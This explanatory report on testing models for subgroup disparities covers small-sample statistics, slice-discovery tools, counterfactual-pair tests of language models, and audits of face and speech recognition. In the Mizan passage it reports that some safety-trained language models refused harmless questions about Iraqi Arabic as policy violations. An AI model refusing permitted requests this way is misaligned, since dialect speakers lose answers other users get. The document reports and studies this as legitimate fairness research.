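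Suppose a model makes 7 errors on 50 people in one group and has an error rate of 10% for everyone else. The group's error rate is 14%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 26%. A test for a gap does not detect one, because the interval includes 10%. A test to certify that the gap is at most 5 points also fails, because the group's true rate could be well above 15%. Whether the model passes therefore depends on whether those who suspect a gap must show that it exists or the developer must show that any gap is within the 5-point limit.

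The evidence required should depend on how the result will be used. If a flag only leads someone to examine the model or collect more data, a false alarm does little harm and a lenient threshold makes sense. A regulator who wants to fine a company needs stronger evidence. A hospital that wants to claim that a model works for disabled patients should have to show that any gap is small.

The dispute about additive effects is partly about definitions. Rahul and colleagues base theirs on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote that intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". On that definition, two disadvantages that merely add up are not an intersectional effect, though they still do harm. If the average error rate is 10% and the effects of disability and living in Wales add up to 8 percentage points, the model is wrong about 18% of disabled people in Wales.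 The harm to them is the same whether or not a regression could have predicted that rate. Rahul and colleagues agree that their test doesn't measure harm, and that a group it doesn't flag may still be harmed.

Whether a test finds an interaction also depends on whether it adds or multiplies the effects of each attribute. Suppose an error rate is 10% for non-disabled men, 20% for non-disabled women, 20% for disabled men and 40% for disabled women. Adding the two 10-point increases gives an expected rate of 30% for disabled women, so the test finds an interaction of 10 points. But each attribute also doubles the error rate, and a test that multiplies these effects expects 40% and finds no interaction.

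A tester looking for the people a model serves worst should therefore rank combined groups by their total gap. The additive test can then help developers decide what to repair. If the effects only add, fixing the model's problems with disability and with region separately should remove most of the gap, but if they interact, developers need to look at the combined group itself.

### What to report when there are too few people

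A tester should not describe a group as free of disparity just because a test found none. For the group of 50 people with 7 errors, a useful report would give the counts, the error rate of 14%, the interval from 7% to 26%, and the rate of 10% for everyone else. It would also state which error rates the test could have detected. Without correction for multiple tests, the test had a good chance of detecting a rate of 25% or more but could easily have missed one of 15%, so the report would conclude that the data are insufficient to tell whether a disparity exists.

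The report should also state how many groups and measures the tester examined, and which ones they chose before seeing the results. Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor can hide real bias by publishing only the most favorable measure, and urge auditors to report every measure they tested. New York's rule lets auditors leave small groups out of the ratios, but leaving them out of the report as well would hide the fact that nobody knows how well the model works for them.

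The best remedy is more data about the group. Adding people at random is inefficient, since a group that makes up 1% of the population gains about one member for every 100 people added, so testers should recruit from the group directly. If they already have many cases but can find the true outcome for only some, they can choose which to check. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) uses the results so far to predict which group is most worth checking next. On census data, this method found the worst-served group after about 100 group checks, well before a random or exhaustive search did. Testers can also use the unchecked cases. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that estimates the missing outcomes and combines them with the known ones, although for a small group those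 estimates need checking too.

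## Testing models of images and language, where no column names the group

The search tools described so far need a table with a column for each attribute. A folder of photographs has no column for headscarves or wheelchairs, and a log of chatbot questions doesn't record how much schooling each person had. Testers can use a program to sort the unlabeled images or texts into clusters and look for clusters where the model makes many errors. They can also write the inputs themselves, stating or implying who the person is, and see whether the model's answers change.

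### Domino

Missing labels can hide dangerous failures. Some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to look for the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, so they often miss the condition in patients who have no drain. Many X-ray collections don't record which images show a drain, so a tester can't simply look up the error rate for patients without one. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* uses this example to introduce Domino, a 2022 tool that researchers still compare newer ones with. It works in three steps:

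1. Embed. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Similar images get nearby coordinates. Domino uses networks such as CLIP, which also give a phrase coordinates close to those of the images it describes.
2. Cluster. The program groups images that have similar coordinates, the same correct answer and the same prediction from the tested model. A cluster with many wrong predictions is a candidate slice.
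3. Describe. The program finds the phrases whose coordinates lie closest to the cluster.

Suppose a model checks passport photos and rejects 300 of 10,000 valid ones. Domino might find a cluster of 200 photos, 80 of them rejected, and match it most closely to the phrase "a woman wearing a headscarf". The error rate would be 40% in that cluster and 2.2% elsewhere, and Domino would not need a record of who wears a headscarf to find this.

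To measure how often Domino succeeds, the Stanford researchers trained 1,235 models on everyday images, medical images and medical recordings, and made each one do badly on a slice they had chosen. Domino recovered 36% of those slices, more than the other methods they tried. Its description exactly matched the slice's name in 35% of settings.

The choice of embedding made a large difference. Methods that used image-and-text networks such as CLIP scored 15 percentage points higher than those that used the tested model's own internal numbers, measured by the share of a slice's top ten images that belonged to it. A poorly suited embedding could also hide some groups of people. If it hardly distinguishes photos of people with hearing aids from photos of people without them, the hearing-aid photos will not form a cluster, however often the model gets them wrong.

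### CB-SLICE

Domino's phrases describe what the images in a cluster have in common, which may have nothing to do with why the tested model failed. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, try to get the explanation from the model itself. Their method requires a concept bottleneck model, which has two parts. One part estimates whether each concept on a list, such as "blonde hair" or "eyeglasses", applies to an image. The other makes the final prediction from those estimates alone, so every error has to involve the concepts. CB-SLICE then works like this:

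1. Take only the cases the model got wrong. Switch each concept on and off, measure how much the final prediction changes, and keep the concepts with the largest effects.
2. Cluster the wrong cases by the model's estimates for those concepts. Favor clusters whose members share both the true concepts and the estimated ones.
3. For each cluster, find the concepts that would do most to move a case out of the cluster if switched. Report them as the explanation, along with whether the model had estimated them correctly.

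One experiment tested models that classified celebrities in photographs as male or female. The researchers already regarded men with blonde hair and women with heavy makeup as groups on which the models failed. In the CB-SLICE clusters that best matched these groups, 84% to 92% of the ten most typical images belonged to the right group, depending on how the researchers trained the model. The share was 63% to 64% for Domino on the same models.

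The explanations can also point to different repairs. In one cluster of blond men, the model had estimated the main concepts correctly but still got the sex wrong. That combination of features occurred in about 1.5% of men and 22% of women, so more photographs of such men would probably help. In other clusters the model estimated a concept incorrectly, so the part that estimates concepts needs work. For one cluster of women's faces, Domino's method produced the explanation "man", which could mislead a developer.

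These explanations require someone to label the concepts in every image, 39 of them for each celebrity photo. CB-SLICE therefore needs the columns that Domino did without, and testers can't use it to name a group that the concept list leaves out. If the model being tested isn't a bottleneck model, the tester must also build one, and it may fail on different people than the original does.

Clustering only the errors also doesn't give an error rate for each group. If 40% of the women in a dataset wear heavy makeup, about 40% of the model's errors on women will involve heavy makeup even if makeup makes no difference. The tester has to check the correctly classified images too to find out whether the model does worse on that group.

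### Can people name the failing group?

Most clustering tools leave it to a person to look at the images and say what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right. The researchers trained a model to detect everyday objects and ran Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, on images of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they also made sets of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 20 images from each of 12 slices, or groups of images, and described the group on which they thought the model did worse. Three students saw each of the 60 slices, which produced 180 guesses.

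The researchers then looked for more images that fitted each description. They found at least 15 images for each of 136 guesses, and counted a guess as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object.

| Source of the images | Correct guesses | Images that fitted the student's description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
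| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Students found both tools' slices easier to describe than the random errors, but that did not mean their guesses were right. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the guess was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all guesses about the two tools' slices. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of these slices, and three different descriptions for 30%.

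A slice whose images share an obvious theme can mislead, because the tools pick out images that the model got wrong. Suppose a model misses broccoli 30% of the time, both in general and on pizza. In 200 pictures of broccoli on pizza, it will miss about 60, and a tool could fill a slice with 20 of those. Someone looking at that slice would conclude that the model fails on broccoli on pizza, although it does no worse there than on other pictures of broccoli.

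The study used pictures of objects, but the same problem could easily arise with people. If a tool produced 20 misclassified faces, most of them dark-skinned women in dim rooms, one viewer might blame skin tone, another the lighting and a third the combination. Each diagnosis leads to a different repair, and the model might do as well on other dark-skinned women, or on other people in dim rooms, as on everyone else. This method also can't find groups that photographs don't reveal, such as deaf people. As with any search result, the tester should check the description on new data, in this case photographs chosen without regard to whether the model classifies them correctly. Johnson and colleagues also suggest that tools show people examples that contradict their guess.

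### Combining demographic labels with lighting and focus

A program can calculate some of the missing columns. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) starts from three face datasets that already include labels such as race and age. For two of them, the program measures each photo's brightness and sharpness and sorts the photos into low, medium and high levels of each. The third already had labels for blur, eyeglasses and similar features. The program then checks every combination of demographic and visual conditions, such as older Asian people in dark, blurred photos, and ranks them from worst to best.

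The researchers tested two kinds of neural network on classifying people as male or female. The largest gap was on the UTKFace dataset, where one network classified 92.3% of all faces correctly but only 65.9% of those in the worst group. The worst single lighting or image-quality category was bright photos, at 86.6%, so the combined group did far worse than one would expect from lighting alone. The gap was about 21 percentage points for both networks on a second dataset and about 8 on the celebrity photos.

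For the UTKFace result, the paper doesn't report which combination did worst, or how the network did on the worst group defined by race and age alone, so readers can't tell how much the visual conditions added. It also doesn't state its minimum group size or give confidence intervals. The reported accuracy of 65.91% implies that the worst group had at least 44 people, because no smaller group could produce that figure. With 29 of 44 correct, the confidence interval would run from 51% to 78%. If the true accuracy were 92.3%, a group of that size would do this badly less than once in a million times. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, although picking the worst of many groups probably exaggerates it.

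The researchers then tried to repair the networks and repeated the audit with the same group definitions. Giving more weight to rare groups in training raised the worst group's accuracy on UTKFace from 65.9% to 74.2% without lowering overall accuracy. Group DRO, which focuses training on the groups with the largest losses, shrank the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy more, from 26.4 to 16.7 points. But almost a third of that improvement came from a drop in overall accuracy, from 92.3% to 89.4%. No method worked best for every dataset and network, and some made the worst group's results worse. Each result comes from a single random seed, so with groups this small, some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

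### Counterfactual pairs

Testers of language models can avoid searching for groups by writing the identity into the input. They make a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for one identity attribute, and compare the outputs. Suppose a company uses a language model to review customer service calls. The model reads a transcript in which the agent is called Daniel and answers the question "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?" The tester changes Daniel to Emily, along with any pronouns, and asks again. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the answer changes.

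In this invented example, the tester does this for 1,000 transcripts.

| | Emily: yes | Emily: no |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel: yes | 620 | 45 |
| Daniel: no | 25 | 310 |

The answer changed in 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, a flip rate of 7%. But language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. To measure this effect, the tester runs every transcript twice without changing the name. If 4% of the answers change anyway, the excess flip rate is 7% − 4% = 3%.

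For a given transcript, let p be the probability that the model answers yes for Daniel and q the probability that it answers yes for Emily.

1. Two runs with Daniel give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p).
2. Two runs with Emily give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q).
3. One run with each name gives different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).
4. Subtracting the average of the two same-name probabilities from the mixed one leaves (p − q)².

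The excess flip rate is therefore the average squared difference between the two probabilities. An excess of 3% could mean that the name completely reverses the answer for 3% of transcripts, or that it shifts the probability by about 17 percentage points for every transcript. The subtraction works only if the tester measures the repeat rate for both names.

The flip rate doesn't show which name the model favors. If half of the changes favored Daniel and half favored Emily, the model would be erratic, but neither name would do worse overall. In the example, 45 changes went against Emily and 25 in her favor, so she got a yes for 64.5% of transcripts and Daniel for 66.5%. Random changes should favor each name about equally often. McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of change, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this split. A tester should report the direction of the changes along with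 the excess flip rate, so that readers can see which name does worse as well as how much the name affects the model's answers.

### The contact-center study

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applies this kind of test to 18 language models, using 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions about an agent's performance, gave a confidence score and wrote coaching notes. Such assessments can affect agents' pay and promotion.

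The researchers changed the agent's apparent gender, ethnicity, religion or disability, the background information supplied with the transcript, or the agent's style of speech. Another language model checked that each new transcript kept its meaning. It rejected 20% of the ethnicity and religion versions, and human reviewers found that at least 98% of the remaining transcripts had kept their meaning.

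The average flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for a small Llama model. Even when the prompt didn't change, the models were inconsistent 3.8% of the time on average. The paper describes this baseline as crucial, but its headline flip rates don't appear to subtract it. The table below subtracts it, assuming that the baseline counts changed answers as the flip rate does.

| What changed | Flip rate | After subtracting 3.80% |
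|---|---|---|
| Agent's gender | 6.78% | 2.98% |
| Agent's ethnicity, name only | 6.02% | 2.22% |
| Agent's ethnicity, name and language | 9.71% | 5.91% |
| Agent's religion, name only | 6.25% | 2.45% |
| Agent's religion, name and language | 9.24% | 5.44% |
| Earlier coaching notes added | 16.44% | 12.64% |

More than half of the flip rate for gender may therefore be unrelated to gender. The subtraction also makes the effect of language look larger. Compared with changing the name alone, adding cues such as a few Spanish words or "Inshallah" multiplies the raw flip rate for ethnicity by 1.6 and the excess that remains after the subtraction by 2.7.

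Some of that effect may come from the extra words themselves. Changing how formally the agent spoke, but not the agent's identity, produced a flip rate of about 7%, slightly more than changing the agent's gender did. A fairer test of the language cues would also add neutral phrases of similar length and subtract the flip rate they cause. The researchers' example of a gender change, from Michael to Priya, has a related problem because it also changes the agent's apparent ethnicity.

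Earlier coaching notes had the largest effect, so if a previous reviewer had unfairly written that certain agents needed more empathy, the model might mark down their later calls as well. Instructions to be fair brought only modest improvements.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe their findings as systematic disparities, but their flip rate and their measure of score changes both count changes in either direction equally. These measures show that the models respond to details that should be irrelevant, but not whether women or Muslims receive lower ratings.

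### Generating pairs in bulk

A tester who writes pairs by hand will cover few combinations of attributes. *GenFair*, by Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), lists eight attributes, including religion, ethnicity, occupation and income. Each has three to five values, which allows 120,000 combinations. The program starts from 15 sentence templates and varies them in three ways borrowed from software testing: it swaps in values from different categories; strengthens, negates or replaces attributes; and tries extremes such as young and old. This produced 37,000 test sentences, of which the researchers used the first 7,000. The program then changes each sentence again to make a pair, and a classifier labels the tone of the model's two responses with terms such as happy, sad or angry. If the tones don't match as expected, GenFair reports a fault.

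GenFair reported faults in 73% of pairs for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3, compared with 54% and 51% for plain templates. An older method that builds sentences from grammar rules reported 39% and 36%. Srinivasan and Abdel conclude that GenFair detects bias better, but many of these faults may not be bias. One of their examples changes a young woman who is a beginner engineer in severe financial hardship into a young man who is a senior engineer in financial hardship, and the two should get different career advice. Another rule changes a nurse who "is recognized" for excellent care into one who "is not recognized", even though the tone is supposed to stay the same. The researchers also collected only one response to each prompt, so they can't say how often the tone would have changed without a change in identity.

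Systematic generation is still useful for making sure a test includes groups such as older women with low incomes. But a higher fault rate is a good result only if the faults are real, and someone has to check that on a sample of pairs.

### Qistas and the disambiguated twin

*Qistas*, a protocol by Alseelawi and Aljumaily (October 2026) for testing how language models treat Iraq's social, religious and regional groups, handles the pairs more carefully. Alseelawi and Aljumaily have published their hypotheses and analysis plan before testing any model, so they can't pick the most striking results afterward.

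One test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. For example, a student from Karbala and a student from Dhi Qar apply for the same scholarship, and one of their files arrives late. The model is told that nothing more is known and asked whose file was late. The right answer is that it can't be determined. In a second version, the model is instead told that the log shows the student from Dhi Qar submitted on time, so the right answer is the student from Karbala.

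The twin shows whether the model can follow the story. If a model gets fewer than 80% of the twins right, its results on the ambiguous questions will be reported as uninterpretable. For other models, the analysis will use only the ambiguous questions on which the model chose a person, and test whether it chose the one who fits the stereotype more than half the time. The comparison is with one-half, even though there are three possible answers, because a model that never says "can't be determined" and picks a person at random would choose the stereotyped one half the time. Comparing with one-third would make that model look biased.

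Another test checks whether a model refuses a harmless request about one group more often than the same request about another. The original plan was to use 30 pairs of requests, but the number was raised to 50 after a calculation showed that 30 would reveal only extreme differences. If the model refuses exactly one of the two requests in 15 of the 50 pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when about 84% of those refusals involve the same group. Every test will be run twice, and a hypothesis will count as supported only if both runs agree. The results will also include how often each model answers, so that one that refuses everyone equally doesn't look fair.

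Their first draft shows how hard it is to write good pairs. One author found faults in 24 of the first 25 groups of questions. Three prompts told the model to do what the test was supposed to observe, for instance by asking for the same depth and style. In another prompt, swapping a single word broke the Arabic grammar, so the two versions differed in more than identity. Five versions in Iraqi dialect were only placeholders, though the project counted them as finished. The authors later found that some stereotypes lead to opposite expectations. A question about traffic violations was unusable because people stereotype women as both less skilled and less reckless drivers.

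### Different treatment and lower accuracy

A counterfactual pair shows whether a model treats two people differently, but not whether it is wrong more often about one of them. Suppose human reviewers check the 70 transcripts in the Daniel and Emily example where the answer changed, and agree with the Daniel answer in 35 and the Emily answer in the other 35. The model is then equally accurate for both names, although Emily gets 20 fewer favorable answers. Accuracy is also a poor guide to flip rate. In the contact-center study, GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-5 mini (83% against 81%) but had a higher flip rate (8.5% against 6.3%).

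A paired test can also miss that a model is less accurate for one group. For example, a chatbot might ignore any statement about where users come from but often misunderstand questions written in a regional dialect. Adding "I am from Basra" to questions in standard Arabic would then produce a flip rate no higher than for identical prompts, but people who write in dialect would still get worse answers. The test misses these errors because they come from differences in wording, which it holds constant.

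To measure accuracy by user group, a tester needs questions with known answers, written the way each group writes. For example, a tester could ask 500 questions in both a standard language and a dialect.

| | Right in dialect | Wrong or refused in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Right in standard language | 385 | 65 |
| Wrong or refused in standard language | 15 | 35 |

The model correctly answers 450 of the 500 questions in the standard language and 400 in dialect, so its accuracy is 90% in one and 80% in the other. Because the questions are the same, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers makes sense because developers fix them differently. The same design works for different languages or levels of written fluency, as long as speakers check that the versions mean the same thing. For disabled users, the tester might compare typed questions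 with ones entered using assistive software, leaving in any characteristic errors.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily found a failure of this kind by accident. Their earlier benchmark, Mizan, was designed to measure how well language models understand Iraqi Arabic. One family of models with extra safety training consistently refused harmless questions about the dialect as policy violations. A user who writes in Iraqi Arabic could therefore get no answer where another user would get a correct one. Their follow-up, Qistas, includes 40% to 50% of its question templates in both standard and Iraqi Arabic, and one of its registered hypotheses is that models refuse the Iraqi versions more often.

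### Stated identities and real users

Invented identities are easy to create and let a tester change one thing at a time. Whether they predict what happens to real people depends partly on how the model gets information about a person's identity. Real call center transcripts include the agent's name, so changing the name in a test closely imitates the real situation. The excess flip rates for names are small, but if they are accurate, they should also apply to real agents with those names.

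The case is weaker for a chatbot whose users seldom state their ethnicity or education. In the contact-center results, the models reacted more strongly when the agent's language also signaled an identity, which suggests that tests using names alone may understate the problem. Similarly, in Mizan, dialect triggered refusals that a test stating the user's identity in standard Arabic would have missed.

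Stating identities in a prompt can also exaggerate differences between groups. In one GenFair prompt, the user asks for career advice after introducing herself as a middle-aged Hispanic female senior engineer with no children. Few people would introduce themselves this way, and a model might reasonably take such details as a request to tailor its answer. One Qistas author objected that naming two groups in an ambiguous question is itself a cue, and the two authors left the disagreement for their final audit. Results from invented people can also depend on wording. In the audit of imaginary Indian people described earlier, rewording the questions weakened or removed the main effect in most models.

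Testers could compare the two methods directly on the same model. They could recruit people who state their own language, education, disability and country, have them phrase a set of questions with known answers, and give the model those versions. They could then ask the same questions in neutral wording, with those identities stated at the top. If the largest accuracy gaps appeared in the same groups with both methods, testers could use invented identities for routine checks. If not, a low flip rate wouldn't be a reason to assume that the model works equally well for real users.

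## Measured gaps in systems that recognise faces, speech and objects

Face, speech and object recognition suit group-by-group testing because the right answer is usually clear. A photograph shows a particular person and a recording contains particular words, so testers can count errors without the two-year wait that checking a prediction of reoffending can involve.

### Guessing sex from a photograph

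The best-known study in this area, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that labels faces as male or female. The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers then grouped into lighter and darker. In 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

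| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the confidence interval for IBM's 34.7% error rate for them runs from roughly 29% to 40%, far above IBM's error rate for any other group. The paper defines these rates as one minus precision, but its other figures fit only if the rates are the share of each group that the software got wrong.

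Skin tone alone doesn't explain the results, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Nearly all its errors on darker faces were women labeled as men. A different cutoff between "male" and "female" would have mislabeled fewer of these women but more men, but users couldn't change the cutoffs the companies had set.

The African photographs were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have caused the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analysed the 437 South African members of parliament, whose photographs had high resolution, consistent lighting and a wide range of skin tones. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%, and all of Microsoft's errors were on photographs of these women.

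In a second audit, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

This is fairly good evidence that publicity reduces gaps. It would be stronger if anyone had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, because without those results nobody can tell whether they improved too. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors would use, so part of their improvement may not carry over to other faces.

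### Matching one face with another

NIST tests how well algorithms submitted by companies can tell who someone is, which can't be inferred from how well they guess sex. For NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. ID Tech Wire reports that in database searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched.

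The two errors follow different patterns because they have different causes. False matches are more common in groups whose members the software is poor at telling apart, even if every photograph is sharp. Missed matches happen when two photographs of the same person look different, which bad lighting, a turned head or ten years of aging can cause for anyone. Software that gives high scores to nearly every pair of faces from one group will produce many false matches for that group but few missed ones.

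NIST's results for September 2026 still show demographic disparities in software that checks whether two photographs show the same person, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, Singal (2026) reports that the ranking of age-estimation algorithms changes with the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold. A shop that buys the top-ranked age checker may therefore not have the best one for its customers.

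### The British police database

Police forces in the UK run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces. A threshold can exclude any face whose similarity score is too low.

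The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the official test of the search software, version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors or police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the database and 3,914 for people not in it. In the table, a false match is a search for someone absent from the database that returned at least one face above the threshold.

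| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False matches, black women | False matches, black men | False matches, Asian people | False matches, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

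At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches for black women produced false matches, compared with 0.04% of searches for white people. Searches for white people produced false matches about as often as the women's 9.9% when the threshold was 0.70. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 widened the difference between the two groups' rates from 10 percentage points to 60 but cut the ratio from about 250 to 6. The ratio of 250 is very uncertain, because the 0.04% amounts to roughly one false match. The 9.9% comes from only 60 women, and the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 points implies an interval from about 5% to 15%, all of it far above the rate for white people.

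At this threshold, the false match rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but black women accounted for the difference. Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men, and white people of both sexes had almost no false matches. A test that compared people only by sex would have suggested a problem for all women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

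Missed matches followed a different pattern from false ones. At a threshold of 0.90, where there were no false matches, the software failed to return the right person in 17.0% of searches for black men, 9.9% for black women, 8.7% for white people and 2.1% for Asian people. Asian people had more false matches than white people but fewer missed ones, which would be expected if the software gave Asian faces higher scores in general. Compared with black women, black men had fewer false matches and more missed ones, although the difference in missed matches fell just short of statistical significance.

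The person harmed by a false match is usually someone whose photograph is already in the database and who becomes a possible suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the race and sex of these people, assuming that police search for the same mix of people as they arrest and use a threshold of 0.70. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top wrong candidates, while white men make up 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the candidates. The candidate shares depend on the test database, which has far more black women relative to other groups than a real one would.

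### Which threshold the police chose

The Home Office's own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. DESIblitz reports that police leaders learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers learned of them that October. The government published the results in December 2025.

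Wilding and Boffey found that police forces successfully lobbied to use the face recognition system in a form known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The two versions differed in their threshold, the minimum score at which the system reports a match. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have cut false matches for black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, and lowered the share of people correctly found by less than two percentage points. But the test used photographs of volunteers that were mostly sharp and well framed. Blurred pictures from security cameras tend to get lower scores even when the match is right, so the police would probably lose more correct matches with a higher threshold than the laboratory did.

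The Home Office says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances" at the setting the police use, where the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps were large. The department also points out that a trained operator and an investigator must check every match. Inspectors found weaknesses in those checks in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough other evidence. The inspectors also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

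### A newer algorithm on the same photographs

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with the same volunteers. Every search for someone in the database gave the right person a score of at least 3,981, and no wrong person scored above 3,051. With any threshold between those values, the software would have made no errors for any group.

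Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a threshold low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches, the false-match rate was 9.1% for black women and 3.5% for white people, though the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of the people in the database, the software missed 9.8% of black women and 4.0% of white men.

The new algorithm is clearly better, and its gaps between groups are smaller even when the overall false match rate is similar. At an overall rate of 2.0%, its rate was 3.8% for black women and 1.5% for white people. With the old software, at an overall rate of 2.7%, the rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.04% for white people.

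The perfect score doesn't prove that the new algorithm will treat everyone equally in practice. The real database has about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike, and the pictures that police submit are often worse than those in the test. The test also ran only about 590 searches for black women who were not in the database. Finding no errors in that many searches is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, or more if photographs of the same woman tend to produce the same errors.

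### Cameras that scan crowds

Police also use live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) describes a laboratory's tests of a system made by the Japanese company NEC and used by London's Metropolitan Police. At the force's settings, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. A small test can miss a real gap, so ID Tech Wire went too far in concluding from this result that "bias was eliminated from the system".

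*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the system at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 and found no significant differences between groups at 55 or 63. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not significant, so a smaller test would be easier to pass.

Results from real deployments can be even less informative about groups. In 2026, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months with a system supplied by NEC (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*; Bot Mutiny, 2026, *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces*). The police counted 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, and put the error rate at 0.00065% of all scans. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) calculates the rate as a share of alerts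 instead. Nine of the 292 alerts were wrong, or 3.1%, which is the more useful figure for an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

Neither percentage shows whether the false alerts fell more heavily on one group, and nine alerts are too few to tell. If a group made up 10% of the people scanned, it would have to receive at least four of the nine for the excess to be statistically significant. The counts also leave out missed matches, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without setting off an alert.

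### Speech

Testers of speech recognition usually measure the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says ten words and the software gets two wrong and leaves one out, the rate is 30%.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's the highest (45% and 23%), so even the best system made more errors for black speakers than the worst system made for white speakers. The average rate was higher for black men (41%) than for black women (30%).

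When the researchers compared short phrases that black and white speakers had said in exactly the same words, the error rate was still about twice as high for black speakers. This suggests that the software struggled with pronunciation, rather than with word sequences specific to dialect grammar, and that the training recordings included too few black speakers. But the white speakers all came from California and the black speakers from the eastern US, so regional accents or recording conditions may account for part of the difference.

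Those systems are now old, and their error rates are a poor guide to current products. But accent gaps have persisted in newer systems. Graham and Roll (2024) found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, was more accurate for native English accents than for non-native ones.

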